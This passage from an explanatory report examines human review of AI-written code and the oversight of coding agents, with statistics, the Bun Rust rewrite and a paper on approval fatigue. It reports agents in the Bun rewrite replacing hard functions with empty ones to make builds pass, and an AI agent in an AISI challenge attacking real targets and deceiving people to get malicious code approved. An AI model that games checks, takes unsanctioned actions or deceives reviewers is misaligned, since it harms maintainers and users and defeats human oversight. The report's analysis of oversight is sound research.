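The merge rate is almost useless for measuring the quality of review, because reviewers who approved everything would push it to 100%. The revert rate is more informative, since bad code that gets past a reviewer should cause trouble later. But it depends on how many faults the code contained as well as how many the reviewers caught. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, so 2% of all changes are faulty and get through review. If AI improves and only 3% are faulty, reviewers could catch just a third of them and the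 same 2% would get through, so the revert rate would stay flat even though the catch rate had fallen by almost half. The revert rate also leaves out security holes that nobody has found yet.

Reviewers don't seem to check AI-written code less carefully than human-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more comments from humans and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones, although they merged faster.

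The number of changes per person seems to matter more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those written with it. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the human review rate fell below 30%. However, their rate was only about 50% before such agents were in use, and it fell only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

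Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, may have even less capacity to review code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A careful project would review these contributors' changes more closely, because they are less likely to know what their changes might break.

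### Bun: 48,700 lines a day

Coding agents can produce more code than people can read. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, he used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which can prevent many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

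The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising, a rate of about 48,700 lines a day. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour for six hours a day, or 2,400 lines a day, keeping up would have taken about 20 reviewers, and one reviewer working alone would have needed 223 working days. These figures are underestimates, because the final change added just over a million lines.

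Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old, but he relied mainly on other checks:

- **The existing tests.** Bun's tests are in a different language from the program itself, so he could run the same ones on both versions. On one Linux system there were more than 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. He skipped and deleted none, and confirmed that they were really running.
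- **AI reviewers.** At least two other copies of Claude examined each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to find reasons why it was wrong.
- **Better instructions.** Some agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Instead of repairing these by hand, Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He says the problem stopped within hours.
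- **A small trial.** He tried the process on three files before using it on all 1,448.
- **A delay before release.** He merged the code once every test passed, but didn't yet consider it ready to release. Further security reviews and automated testing with unusual inputs followed.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents produced the translation in about two days. Most of the 11 days therefore went into getting it to compile and pass the tests. Sumner's work resembled the auditors' work in Grønsund and Aanestad's shipping study, where they looked for the cause of an error so that they could prevent similar ones.

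Two days after the merge, Liu (2026), a software developer, objected that no human had read the whole codebase. Liu argued that tests check known behaviour on known paths, not what happens under extreme load or when several processes change the same data at once.

Some faults got past the tests. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all of which his team has fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the line carried out an action and checked the result. Rust removes such lines from the version that users get, so everything worked in the developers' own version, but the action never happened for users. A person comparing the two programs line by line could easily have missed this too.

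The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one, so the translation was probably worthwhile. But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program already defines almost everything the new one should do. For a new payment page, someone has to decide on the right behaviour and write tests for it. If an agent writes both the page and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will still pass.

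### A contribution that people refused

People can still stop dangerous code when they have time to investigate it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several AI models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and tried to deceive people into approving it.

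Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the problem and warned the project's maintainer, the developer who decides which changes to accept. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir didn't know he was dealing with an AI, and began to doubt his judgement when it argued back. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed he had been right. The maintainer also found the code malicious and rejected it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

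Demir could test the code himself, so he didn't have to choose between his first impression and the agent's assurances. The participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment had no comparable test, and often gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The project's procedure also helped Demir, because the code would have stayed out of the project even if nobody had responded. AISI's staff were on the loop and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agent had acted.

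The project was also lucky, since nobody had assigned Demir to check the code. One success can't show how often maintainers catch malicious contributions, especially since the ones they accept may never be discovered.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she starts to approve steps out of habit. Over months, she also loses skills and becomes less able to recognise mistakes. The argument draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that automation leaves people poorly prepared for the rare moments when they most need to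 step in.

They also warn that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim.

They propose six kinds of remedy:

- Add friction at important moments, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Ask for approval only where human judgement matters, and show related actions together.
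- Monitor the quality of oversight, for example by planting errors or tracking review times. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could misuse this as surveillance.
- Train people to evaluate AI output, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- Schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks.
- Choose competent overseers who don't benefit from approving, and don't judge them by the volume of output.

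The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the argument about fatigue but is weak evidence of a lasting loss of ability, because a tester who clicks through the sixtieth prompt may be alert again the next morning. The testers who saw the most prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. The Polish colonoscopy study is more relevant to lasting deskilling, though it was observational and concerned a different skill.

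Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied seem to have run short of time more than they lost skill. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. The company's target also counted merged changes rather than careful reviews, the kind of incentive that Mitchell and colleagues want employers to remove.

Their warning about training is plausible but still a hypothesis. Anthropic's figures suggest that approvals would be a poor training signal, since the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

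Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine user only has to judge a page, whereas an agent user has to authorise actions while a plan is under way. The increase in interruptions among experienced users could be a sign of adaptation or a side effect of switching off the prompts.

Asking users for approval less often is more promising than adding friction to every prompt, which would probably backfire given how many users already switch the prompts off. Auto mode uses a fast filter, then a slower check that makes the final decision. The fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and about 93% of dangerous ones. If five out of 1,000 actions are dangerous, a user who has to approve everything sees one dangerous action in every 200 prompts. If Claude Code asked her only about the actions that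 the fast filter flagged, she would see about 89 prompts per 1,000 actions, and roughly one in 19 would be dangerous. The filter would let through about one dangerous action per 3,000 actions without asking her. But she might catch far more of the dangerous actions it did flag, because people are better at spotting things that are less rare. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with only the flagged prompts.
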